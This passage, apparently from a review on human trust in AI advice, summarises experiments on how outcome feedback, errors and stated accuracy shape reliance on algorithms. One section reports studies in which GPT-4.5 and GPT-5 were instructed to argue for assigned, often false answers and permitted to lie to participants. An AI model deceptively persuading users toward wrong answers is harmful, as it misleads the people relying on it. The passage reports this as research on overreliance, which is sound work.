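Even if a result changes someone's estimate of the AI, it may have little effect on their next decision. In the original analysis, the odds of letting the AI answer were five or six times as high at an estimate of 100 as at an estimate of 0. If the same relationship holds when one person's estimate changes, a 7-point fall after a failure would reduce a 30% chance of using the AI to just under 28%. The researchers did not model estimates and decisions together, so it is unclear how often people revise their opinion of an AI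 but keep using it as before.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the best-known research on reactions to errors, found that people give up on algorithms too readily. It reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. One group made 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Another saw a statistical model's forecasts and the results, a third made their own forecasts and saw the model's and the results, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, with $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

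The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. In one study, the human alternative was another participant's forecasts, and people were still less likely to choose the model after seeing it err.

Someone who expected near-perfect forecasts from an algorithm should lose some confidence in it after several misses. The participants' mistake was to choose the human despite evidence that the human was worse. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same error. The studies do not show how people behave when they can accept or reject each piece of advice, because participants had to commit to one forecaster for all ten students.

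Later evidence is mixed. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, note that few experiments have repeated this kind of sequence. Of those they review, Prahl and Van Swol (2017) and Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) found that after errors, people reduced their reliance on an algorithm's advice more sharply than on a human's. Several others found that reliance grew as people watched an algorithm make accurate predictions. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and contrast this with studies in which people had seen the algorithm err. Both findings could be true if people start with high expectations of algorithms and lower them after seeing mistakes.

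People can also react too little to errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success paid $0.50. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, a drop of 6 cents. Bids equal to the expected earnings at the observed success rates would have been $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a drop of 20 cents. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted that they could. Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more than errors on complex ones, but found no significant difference.

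### Recovery after bad advice

Both models predict that people will recover from a single error if good advice follows. Under the error-correcting rule with a learning rate of 0.2, less than a fifth of a failure's effect remains after eight more results. In the counting model, the failure stays in the count, but each new success makes it a smaller part of the total.

In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller tested this with 87 people who played managers of a flood protection organisation. In each of ten rounds, participants forecast a river's water level, saw an adviser's forecast, revised their own and learned the true level. Half believed the adviser was an algorithm and half believed it was a human expert, but both groups saw the same forecasts. The adviser's first forecast was badly wrong, and following it cost players 30% of their starting money, but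 the other nine were good.

From the first round to the second, the weight of advice changed by about the same amount for both advisers, so there was no sign of a harsher reaction to the algorithm. From the second round to the tenth, it rose by 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert, or by 0.32 after the researchers controlled for initial expectations. That difference is large compared with the average weight of 0.36, but it comes from 76 people, and only the 0.32 figure was significant at the 5% level. The screen also showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which gave participants a reason to treat the first miss as an exception.

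### The same record from an AI, a person or dice

An algorithm and a person usually make different errors, so reactions to the two are hard to compare. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), a study from Helsinki, solved this problem by showing 900 people identical records. Participants saw 24 rows, each with eight successes and failures, and decided for each row whether to count on a success next. Depending on their group, they believed the rows showed stock predictions by an AI, stock predictions by a person, or dice rolls against an unknown threshold. The researchers removed the fastest and slowest participants and analyzed the remaining 810.

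Participants counted on a success more often after mostly successful rows than after mostly unsuccessful ones. The difference was 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the person and 30 for the dice. The AI and the person did not differ significantly in a simple test, but they did in a regression on all the individual decisions. In that regression, participants were slightly more willing to count on the AI than on the person after a mostly unsuccessful row. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people punished an AI's errors more harshly than a person's, although these participants were judging strangers' records and had no forecasts of their own to defend.

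The rows also help distinguish the two models of updating. The sequence 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 and its mirror image 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 both contain six successes, so counting gives the same estimate. An error-correcting rule that starts at 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.2 ends at 0.78 for the first sequence and 0.65 for its mirror image. Across such pairs, people judging an AI or a person responded almost equally to early and late successes, as counting predicts. When judging dice, people were 14 points less likely to rely on another success when the successes came late, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. However, participants saw all eight results at once, and users who see an AI's results one at a time may give more weight to the latest.

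Herold and colleagues then told participants how many of their own 24 decisions had been right, and let them choose whether one more row would come from an AI or a person. The researchers had varied the correct answers at random so that some participants did well and others badly. Doing well raised the share who stayed with the AI from 47% to 65%, and the share who stayed with the person from 12% to 25%. The two effects did not differ significantly.

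### Rejecting advice and rejecting it again

Gill and colleagues used Rock-Paper-Scissors to study how people react to the result of one decision when they make the next. In each round, a player made a first choice, saw an algorithm's recommendation, and then kept the choice or switched. Once the opponent's move was revealed, the player could see what the final choice earned and what the other choice would have earned. The algorithm came from a programming contest and looked for patterns in the opponent's earlier moves. In the main condition, 88 players had the algorithm's help for 50 rounds against people who had no help.

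The advice was only slightly better than chance. Always following it would have raised a player's chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and lowered the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. At those rates, the average score would take more than a thousand rounds to differ clearly from breaking even, so players could learn almost nothing about the algorithm from a single round. They still reacted to single rounds, as the table shows.

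| What happened in the last round | Rejected the next advice | Rejected it, counting only advice that contradicted the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice and won | 21.1% | 15.5% |
| Followed the advice and drew | 28.1% | 27.5% |
| Followed the advice and lost | 33.4% | 37.1% |
| Rejected the advice and won | 55.2% | 79.0% |
| Rejected the advice and drew | 56.3% | 79.4% |
| Rejected the advice and lost | 38.9% | 58.0% |

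Players who had rejected advice tended to reject it again. They were as likely to do so after a draw as after a win, and even after a loss they were more likely to reject the next piece of advice than players who had lost by following it. Part of this pattern arises because some people reject more advice than others regardless of the outcome. In the raw figures for all advice, the odds of rejection were 3.2 times as high after rejecting advice and winning as after following it and drawing. The ratio fell to 1.8 in a regression that compared each player only with their own other rounds.

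Players paid attention to the result of the option they had not chosen only when they had lost. After rejecting contradicting advice and losing, they became more likely to reject advice again, unless they saw that the advice would have won. After following it and losing, they became more likely to reject the next advice if their own first choice would have won. A user who was only counting the algorithm's successes would record its result in every round, whether or not they had followed it. Gill and colleagues conclude that players judged the algorithm more strictly than themselves.

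Over longer stretches, players responded to both good and bad advice. Those who saw more winning recommendations in the first five rounds rejected less advice later (a correlation of −0.29), and those who saw more losing recommendations in the first 25 rounds rejected more (0.30). Players rejected about half of the advice that contradicted them. Their average score was 50.13, where 50 is break-even. The half of the players who rejected less advice beat their opponents, while the other half did worse than theirs.

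These reactions depended on the opponent. When all 176 participants played against a copy of the algorithm advising them, they rejected 43.9% of the advice, up from 35.2%, and losing after following advice no longer made them more likely to reject it. The study was exploratory, and players had some reason to doubt the advice in this task, since no algorithm can predict an opponent who chooses at random.

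### Wrong advice with a good result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck or someone else's effort determined the result. A user with this bias loses less trust in the AI after wrong advice if the final answer was still right. Someone who often catches the AI's errors would then overestimate its accuracy, because they would give too little weight to the errors they corrected.

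Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, gave 35 students 60 puzzles with rotated objects. A student picked the image that seemed to match a target, an AI identified the object in that image, and the student then confirmed or withdrew the choice. In the most important cases, the student had picked the wrong image and the AI also made a mistake. When the AI named another wrong object, which still suggested that the choice was wrong, 62.7% of final decisions were right and trust fell by 0.8 points on average. When the AI named the target, falsely confirming the choice, only 24.2% of final decisions were right and trust fell by 7.0 points.

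Kim and colleagues interpret this as outcome bias, but false confirmation was also worse advice. It encouraged students to keep a wrong answer, while the other errors gave them a reason to reconsider. A user who cares whether the AI helps should react differently to these two kinds of error. A stronger test would keep the AI's error the same and vary only the final result.

### Inferring trust from choices

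Researchers can also estimate trust from people's behavior. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person is always in one of a few unobserved states. They labelled the model's three states low, medium and high trust, according to how often people in each state accepted advice. A person's background and the first case determine the probability of starting in each state. After each decision, the person may move to another state, with probabilities that depend on the next case and the feedback on the last one. The new state, together with the same case and feedback, determines the probability that the person accepts the next piece of advice.

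The researchers fitted the model to 245 people who each made 20 predictions about whether someone earned more than $50,000. The AI was right on 15 of the 20, and participants received feedback every time. The model predicted their choices better than several alternatives, including an error-correcting rule in which trust moved toward the latest experience, its own past average and a personal baseline. That rule sometimes described the average acceptance rate about as well, but it predicted individuals' choices significantly worse. The Delft data show a similar difference between the average and individuals. The average changed smoothly, while individual estimates mostly stayed the same and occasionally jumped.

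In the fitted model, trust was more likely to fall after the AI gave a wrong answer than after it gave a right one. Among people in the medium-trust state who had followed the advice, the chance of dropping to low trust was 11.5 percentage points higher if the advice was wrong. Right advice made trust slightly more likely to rise, but only among people who had rejected it. Trust was more stable when mistakes had worse consequences. The model's predictions got worse when Li and colleagues removed the effect of feedback on trust, and also when they removed its direct effect on the next decision. The second result suggests that feedback can change what people do without first changing their general trust in the AI. However, the model defines the trust states by behaviour, so a person in the "low trust" state might have been confident in their own answers.

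## Learning how reliable the AI is overall

A user who sees a series of results can learn how often the AI is right, and should then rely more on an accurate AI than on an inaccurate one. Testing whether feedback has this effect requires showing outcomes to some people and withholding them from others who use the same AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with conversations about reasoning questions, and Ahn and colleagues had earlier tested it with predictions about speed dating. In both studies, feedback clearly changed how much people relied on the AI, but its effect on their accuracy was small or uncertain.

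### Five conversations with an AI adviser

In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues had 123 psychology students answer 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was which way a helium balloon moves when the car carrying it accelerates forward. Students also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. The questions were hard enough that the average student got only 49% right, about the same as guessing.

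Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers assigned the AI an answer to argue for, which could be true or false, and gave it permission to lie. The instructions for students mentioned only "an advisor" that might not always be correct. After each new answer, the screen showed the correct one.

The first four conversations gave the AI a track record. Depending on the student's group, it argued for the correct answer in all four, in two, or in none. The conversations covered two questions the student had confidently answered correctly and two they had confidently answered incorrectly. In every group, the AI agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so students could not judge it by how often it shared their opinion.

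The fifth conversation tested the effect of this record. It covered a question on which the student had little confidence, and the AI always argued against the student's answer. The AI was right for about half of the students, regardless of its record. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 other students, who received no feedback. The table shows how often students adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

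| AI's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times in a row. With feedback, the two differed by 34 percentage points, a statistically significant effect of feedback. The results for the AI that was right half the time are less certain, because its success rate did not differ significantly from that of either other AI.

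Some students would have changed an uncertain answer without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is the student's confidence as a fraction, so the chance falls from one half at no confidence to zero at certainty. Average confidence on the final questions was only 21%, so the expected rate was about 40%. Even after four errors and four corrections, the AI that was never right persuaded significantly more students than that.

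Following the AI was not necessarily unreasonable. When two independent sources disagree on a two-option question, the better choice is the source more likely to be right. By the same formula, a student with 21% confidence has about a 60% chance of being right. Suppose the student expected the AI to be right 80% of the time. Under Bayesian counting, four failures would lower that estimate to 44% if the expectation counted as much as five past cases, but only to 67% if it counted as much as twenty. In the second case, the student should still follow the AI, because 67% is higher than 60%. Four errors are strong evidence, but people who have used similar systems for years may have firm opinions about such systems.

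### Doubting the answer without doubting the AI

Students who received no feedback noticed some of the false arguments. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the AI that was always right persuaded 83% of the students who had disagreed with it, while the AI that was never right persuaded 53%. Students felt sure of their answers to these questions, so they had some knowledge with which to resist. But the false arguments did not make them more skeptical of the AI later. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

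Students' ratings at the end of the session were more sensitive to the AI's correctness than their behaviour was. Students rated how often the AI had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. Without feedback, the average rating was 3.0 for an AI that was always right and 4.0 for one that was never right. With feedback, the ratings were 3.0 and 5.6. Students who had seen feedback also gave the AI that was never right only 2.5 for reliability, meaning how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. Yet 61% had just followed its advice, which a questionnaire alone would not have shown.

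Learning the AI's average reliability also did not help students recognise its individual errors. Among students who received feedback, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 96% when its final answer was false. Across all three groups with feedback, the AI persuaded students 76% of the time when its final answer was true and 82% when it was false, not a significant difference. Students' accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. The design made improvement unlikely, because the AI's record did not predict whether its last answer would be true. Learning the average would be more useful with an AI whose accuracy stays the same from one case to the next.

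### Confident answers and one-line hints

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants may have differed in more than feedback. In the third, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder by choosing as the final question the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average) and having the AI always argue for the wrong answer. About half of the students had no conversations and instead saw a single line from the AI that gave an answer without reasons.

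The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer for the AI's wrong one, which is agreement when the AI is wrong.

| Type of advice and earlier record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, never right | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, never right | 6% | 16% |

The study's abstract presents the four conversation figures as its main result, but they come from this experiment alone, not from all four experiments pooled. Without feedback, the AI that was never right appeared more persuasive than the one that was always right (48% against 38%), but the difference was not significant. With feedback, the AI's record had a large effect in the expected direction.

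Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI tends to start high, and that people lose trust when they see errors rather than gain it when they see successes. The first two experiments fit this conclusion, since an AI that persuades 90% of people without feedback can't persuade many more with it. The third experiment fits less well. Feedback about an AI that had always been right raised the share of students it persuaded from 38% to 67%, a difference of about three standard errors with some 50 students in each group. The AI was wrong on this one occasion, so accurate feedback about its good record increased overreliance.

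Conversations persuaded students more often than hints did (42% against 17% overall). When students received feedback, their odds of adopting the AI's answer in conversations were nearly eight times as high if the AI had always been right as if it had always been wrong. With hints, they were about five times as high, but the difference between these two effects was not significant. People may therefore treat an AI's answer much like a cue in Brunswik's sense, and learn how often it is right without needing any rapport with the AI. The evidence is not conclusive, and the AI's record had a somewhat larger effect in conversations on a secondary measure, the change in students' confidence (p = 0.049).

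### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some participants discussed the questions with another participant and others with GPT-5, a newer model. Jones and colleagues recruited US adults online and gave feedback to everyone who received advice. They compared advisers that had been right in all four earlier conversations with advisers that had been right in two of them. Like the AI, the human advisers had to argue for assigned answers, whatever they believed.

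Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In the final conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly. A good record helped the AI significantly more than it helped the humans.

This doesn't mean that people generally learn faster about AIs than about other people, because the human advisers also gave worse arguments. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Someone who learned that a human adviser had been right could still find the explanation unconvincing. When advisers had perfect records, people thought the humans and the AIs were wrong about equally rarely, but rated the AIs as more reliable (5.4 against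 4.3 out of 7). When Herold and colleagues showed people identical records and no arguments, reactions to an AI and a person were much more alike.

The AI's greater influence did not lead to better decisions. In the final conversation, it persuaded 78% of people when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, while human advisers persuaded 65% and 33%. If an adviser is right half the time, these rates imply a final accuracy of about 58% with the AI and 66% with a human. People relied less on human advisers but seemed better at telling when those advisers were wrong. Being right affected persuasion more for human advisers than for the AI, but this difference was not statistically significant and needs a larger test.

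The fourth experiment also tested whether a good record raises trust above its starting level. Among participants who disagreed with the AI, it persuaded 83% in the first conversation and 90% in the last, after a perfect record. This increase was not significant, but the comparison was slightly unfair because more of the first answers were true. An unplanned analysis used a baseline group in which the truth of the first answer was random, and found an increase from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). The increase was only marginal when the baseline was all first conversations and the analysis adjusted for truth.

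### Error or deception

Outcome feedback shows users that an answer was wrong, but not why. Jones and colleagues asked students how likely it was that the AI had made errors or had bad information, and that someone had instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer. With feedback, students whose AI was never right rated the likelihood of these explanations at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, respectively. Ratings were also almost equal when the AI was right half the time (4.9 for both) and when it was always right (4.3 and 4.2).

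The second explanation was true, since GPT-4.5 could answer the questions correctly when the researchers didn't tell it to do otherwise. A user who mistakes deception for ignorance may keep trusting the AI on topics that it seems to know well. More feedback of the same kind would not correct this mistake, because honest errors and lies both show up as wrong answers. The conversation itself may offer some clues to deception. In the third experiment, students without feedback rated the AI that was never right as more deceptive than the one that was always right, although they did not rate it as wrong more often.

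### How far the conversation results apply

The AI's record consisted of four conversations in one session, so the results do not show what people would learn over months of use. An AI that is always wrong is also unusual, and in a two-option task, anyone who noticed the pattern could choose the opposite answer and do as well as with a perfect AI. The AI that was right half the time is closer to an unreliable real product, and feedback changed how much people relied on it less.

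The researchers also told the AI to persuade people, and in the final conversation it always disagreed with them. An ordinary assistant would usually give the answer it considers correct, and its errors might be easier or harder to notice than deliberate falsehoods. In the first two experiments, the final questions were ones students felt unsure about, which helps explain success rates near 90%. Students were not paid for correct answers, so they may have had little reason to resist.

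GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned its assigned answer, usually when that answer was false. It did so in 8% of conversations in the third experiment, and rarely persuaded anyone in those conversations. An AI that kept to its assigned answer more consistently might have persuaded more students. The evidence for the main difference between feedback and no feedback is still fairly strong, because the difference appeared with both uncertain and confident answers, and with random assignment in the third experiment.

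### Feedback on speed-dating predictions

Ahn and colleagues studied more ordinary advice, from a statistical model that did not try to persuade anyone. The model was right on about 79% of cases outside its training data and was, on average, more accurate than participants' first estimates. The researchers ran the same experiment twice, with 800 people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and 711 through Prolific. Each person either received feedback or did not, and saw one of two kinds of explanation or none.

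Feedback raised the weight of advice in both experiments, by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first and 0.27 in the second. The explanations had smaller, inconsistent effects, and feedback worked about equally well with or without them. In the conversation experiments, by contrast, feedback mostly reduced reliance on the AI.

Accuracy improved less. Ahn and colleagues found that feedback reduced the absolute error, the distance between the final estimate and the outcome, by 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, the reduction was 0.05 and not statistically significant, but this result depends on which cases the analysis excludes. With the planned cut-off of 5 percentage points between the first estimate and the AI's prediction, the reduction was 0.13 and statistically significant.

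### Moving past the AI's estimate

Ahn and colleagues investigated why accuracy had not improved as much as reliance. They found that feedback had made people's responses more extreme. People moved past the AI's estimate in 21.3% of cases with feedback, compared with 8.5% without it. They moved away from the AI's estimate in 6.6% of cases with feedback, compared with 3.2% without it.

They call moving past the AI's estimate "overtrust" and moving away from it "undertrust", and argue that feedback increases both. But someone who fully trusts the AI should adopt its estimate exactly. A person who goes from 50% to 100% after the AI estimates 75% is more confident than the AI, and trust alone does not explain the extra 25 points.

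Another possible explanation is that, after seeing a few outcomes, people moved their estimates toward 0 or 100% whatever they thought of the AI. Each couple either wanted a second date or did not, so the feedback always showed that the correct answer was 0 or 100%. In the first experiment, the screen also showed scores for the person's estimate and the AI's. In one example, the AI's estimate of 72% scored 0.92 when the couple matched, and people could see afterward that an estimate of 100% would have scored higher.

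Absolute error rewards them for doing so. If a couple has a probability p of wanting a second date and a person gives an estimate of f, the expected absolute error is

p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × f

When p is above 0.5, this falls steadily as f rises, so the best estimate is always 100%. The participants' bonus depended on squared error instead:

p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f²

This is lowest when f equals p, so the payment rule rewards people for giving the probability they actually believe. The table shows the difference for a couple with a 75% chance of wanting a second date.

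| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, the person's first estimate | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75%, the AI's estimate | 1 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 100%, past the AI's estimate | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

By absolute error, the person who goes to 100% does best. By squared error, that person loses everything gained by listening to the AI.

The results match this pattern. Absolute error kept improving until the weight of advice reached about 2, well past full adoption of the AI's estimate. On squared error, which determined people's pay, feedback had no reliable effect in either experiment or in both combined (p = 0.92). Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that feedback led to more large errors, which squared error penalises more heavily. So the improvement in the first experiment may partly reflect bolder estimates rather than better judgment.

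Bolder estimates could also explain some of the moves away from the AI. Suppose a person first says 90%, the AI says 70%, and the person then says 100%. Ahn and colleagues would count the resulting weight of advice, −0.5, as undertrust, even though the person and the AI both expect a second date. Bolder estimates could also explain part of the rise in the average weight of advice, since more people moved past the AI's estimate. A task with graded outcomes, such as house prices, would help separate trust from a habit of guessing at the extremes.

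Moving past the AI's estimate can be correct. If a person and an AI have independent evidence and both lean toward the same answer, the combined evidence justifies more confidence than either has alone. That justification was weak here because the AI and the participants used much the same information about each couple. Still, a weight of advice above 1 does not by itself show that someone trusted the AI too much.

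### After advice did harm

Ahn and colleagues also examined how one case affected the next. They predicted the weight of advice on each case from how far the person had followed the AI on the previous case, whether the AI's estimate on that case had been worse than the person's own first estimate, and the combination of the two. The combination identifies cases in which following the AI did harm.

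People who received feedback followed the AI less after harmful advice (a standardised effect of −0.19), while the effect without feedback was close to zero (0.03). Only people who received feedback could know that the AI had harmed them, so this difference is good evidence that they reacted to the outcomes. It fits the finding of Dietvorst and colleagues that people turn away from algorithms after seeing them err, although here advice counted as harmful only if it made the person's own estimate worse.

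People's next estimates were also less accurate after harmful advice. The effect on absolute error was 0.38 with feedback and 0.11 without it. Since the AI was usually better than the participants, following it less would tend to make them less accurate. But people without feedback couldn't have known the advice was harmful, and the effect for them just missed significance (p = 0.053). Something other than a reaction to the outcome may therefore explain part of the link between harmful advice and later error.

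Ahn and colleagues also report that feedback generally increases trust over time, because people with feedback who followed the AI more on one case also followed it more on the next. This shows that reliance persisted, not that it grew, since someone who always followed the AI 60% of the way would show the same persistence without ever trusting it more. The comparison between groups is better evidence that feedback raised reliance, though the reservation about extreme estimates still applies. The sequential analysis shows that reliance, while higher on average with feedback, dropped temporarily after the AI had misled someone.

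### Stated and observed accuracy

Users may learn about an AI's accuracy from a stated figure and from its results. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) studied how people use both. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 predictions, participants gave their own answer, saw a model's answer, and could then change theirs.

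Some people heard nothing about the model's accuracy, and others heard that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. The researchers built a separate model for each figure, so all the statements were true, but the models gave identical answers on the 40 cases. After 20 predictions, a single screen showed each person's accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%. Everyone saw this screen, so the experiment compares different claims about accuracy, not feedback with no feedback.

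Before the summary, people followed the models with stated accuracies of 90% and 95% more than the other models. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. This fell to 1.4% after the summary. The effect of stated accuracy on how much people said they trusted the model shrank similarly. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

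A second experiment used a model that was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases. People who saw it get all 20 right still followed it more if they had heard that its accuracy was 90% rather than 60%. Among people who saw it get 55% right, the claimed accuracy no longer made a significant difference to their behaviour.

Yin and colleagues ran a third experiment, with 1,042 people, to isolate the effect of observed accuracy. The model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases, depending on the group, but gave everyone the same answers on the last 20, so any difference in the second half had to come from what people had seen or been told earlier. People switched to the model's answers more often when its earlier record was better, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Stated accuracy still had an effect too, even among people who had observed an accuracy of 55%. The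 stated accuracies were further apart than in the second experiment, which may explain why their effect was detectable this time.

It makes sense for people to use both the stated and the observed accuracy, because the stated figure is based on more cases and the observed one comes from the cases at hand. Yin and colleagues also found signs that people trusted the model more if its observed accuracy was higher than their own, except when the model did much worse than its stated accuracy. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that showing users a summary of both their own score and the model's can raise their trust in a mediocre model if their own score is worse.

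Earlier research described by Yin and colleagues suggests that people can learn an AI's accuracy without being told what it is. Yu and colleagues had people look for faulty items on a simulated production line with help from an automated system, and gave them feedback as they went. People's trust settled at a level correlated with the system's accuracy, although the system's failures affected trust more than its successes did.

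A stated accuracy figure can mislead people on its own. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception using a machine's predictions. They trusted the predictions more when they saw an accuracy figure than when they saw none, even if the figure was 50%, which is no better than chance. Explaining the percentage as a frequency largely removed this effect. Yin and colleagues did not find a similar effect for low figures, and people in their study followed models with stated accuracies of 60% or 70% about as often as models with no stated accuracy.

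Some systems also show a confidence level for each prediction. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) compared how this confidence and the model's overall accuracy affect trust. According to Ahn and colleagues' summary, stated accuracy, observed accuracy and model confidence all had an effect, but confidence had the smallest.

### Why feedback can raise or lower reliance

Feedback should bring people's reliance on an AI closer to what its accuracy justifies, so whether they should come to rely on it more or less depends on how accurate they expected it to be. If an AI is right 80% of the time, the same results should lead someone who expected 60% to rely on it more and someone who expected 95% to rely on it less.

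How much people relied on the AI before getting feedback can explain most of the difference between the two main studies. Students in the first two conversation experiments adopted the AI's answer about nine times in ten without feedback, so learning its record could lower their reliance much more than raise it. When students were confident in their own answers, they relied on the AI less at first, and feedback then moved their reliance in both directions. Ahn and colleagues used a fairly accurate model that did not argue for its answers. Without feedback, people usually moved only part of the way toward the model's answer, which left more room for reliance to rise.

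A person's own accuracy also matters, because an AI that falls short of expectations may still be right more often than they are. The feedback in the speed-dating study let people see whether their own estimates had been worse than the model's, and in the first experiment it showed both scores side by side. This comparison may have encouraged some people to follow the model more.

The explanation based on starting trust is still an inference, because neither study compared people's initial expectations with how their reliance changed after feedback. A stronger test would measure those expectations first, then randomly vary both the AI's accuracy and whether people see the outcomes. If the explanation is right, feedback about the same AI should raise reliance among people who expected too little of it and lower reliance among people who expected too much.

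A change in perceived accuracy can't easily explain some older results. In the honours study by Arkes and colleagues, participants who received feedback followed the rule less, although they already knew how often it was right.

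## Learning which pieces of advice to accept

A user who learns that an AI is right 80% of the time knows how much to rely on it overall, but not which of its answers to reject. To tell which to reject, the user needs a sign that appears more often with the AI's errors than with its correct answers. This could be a feature of the case, the AI's stated confidence, its explanation, or the user's own certainty. Outcome feedback can teach the user how well the sign predicts errors.

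### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 two-option cases. Each case has a photograph, and 25 of the photographs are blurred. A user with no opinion of their own about the answers follows the AI on the 75 clear cases and chooses the other option on the 25 blurred ones. Their score depends on how many of the AI's 20 errors are on blurred cases.

| | Blur unrelated to errors | Blur weakly related | Blur strongly related |
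|---|---|---|---|
| AI right on blurred cases (of 25) | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| AI right on clear cases (of 75) | 60 | 65 | 72 |
| Agreement when the AI is right | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| Agreement when the AI is wrong | 75% | 50% | 15% |
| Final score | 65 | 75 | 89 |

The first column applies to a user who knows only the AI's average accuracy. This user does best by following the AI every time, which gives a score of 80.

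In the second column, the user tells right advice from wrong fairly well but still scores less than 80. The AI is right on 15 of the 25 blurred cases, so choosing the opposite answer on those cases loses more correct answers than it gains. If this user could judge 20 of the blurred cases correctly without the AI, they would score 85 using the same weak sign.

To find out which column applies, the user has to keep separate counts for blurred and clear cases, which takes longer than learning a single average. Twenty cases will include about five blurred ones. If the sign is weak, the AI will get about three of those five right, but an AI that was equally accurate on both kinds of case would also get three or fewer right about 26% of the time. Learning takes even longer if nobody has told the user to look at blur rather than another feature, such as colour or size.

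### Learning to read the AI's confidence

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn such a link without other cues. Their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. The colours always had equal numbers of dots and the AI was right half the time, so neither looking carefully nor knowing the AI's average accuracy helped.

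The meaning of the AI's confidence differed between four groups. Accuracy rose in all of them over 50 trials.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy, first ten trials | Accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: high when right, low when wrong | 62% | 86% |
| Too high throughout | 55% | 87% |
| Too low throughout | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: low when right, high when wrong | 42% | 69% |

In the standard group, participants accepted 72% of right answers at first and 90% at the end, while their acceptance of wrong answers fell from 48% to 18%, so their d' rose from about 0.6 to 2.2. They had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, since a general increase in trust would have raised both rates.

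Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a version of the error-correcting rule that adjusts two numbers instead of one. The first, b, is the person's general trust in the AI. The second, w, is the weight they give to its confidence. Together they determine how accurate the person thinks the AI is on a particular case:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. After each result, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, both numbers change:

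new b = old b + learning rate × (result − perceived accuracy)

new w = old w + learning rate × (result − perceived accuracy) × log-odds of stated confidence

In the fitted model, people started with a b (general trust in the AI) of about 0.60 and a w (weight on its stated confidence) of about 0.69. If the learning rate is 0.2 and the AI makes a mistake after stating 90% confidence, b falls to 0.42 and w to 0.30, because the person had put its chance of being right at 89%. If the AI had stated 10% confidence, the person would have put that chance at only 29%, and the same mistake would lower b only to 0.54 and raise w to 0.82. A mistake made at low confidence can therefore reduce someone's general trust in an AI while teaching them to pay more attention to its confidence.

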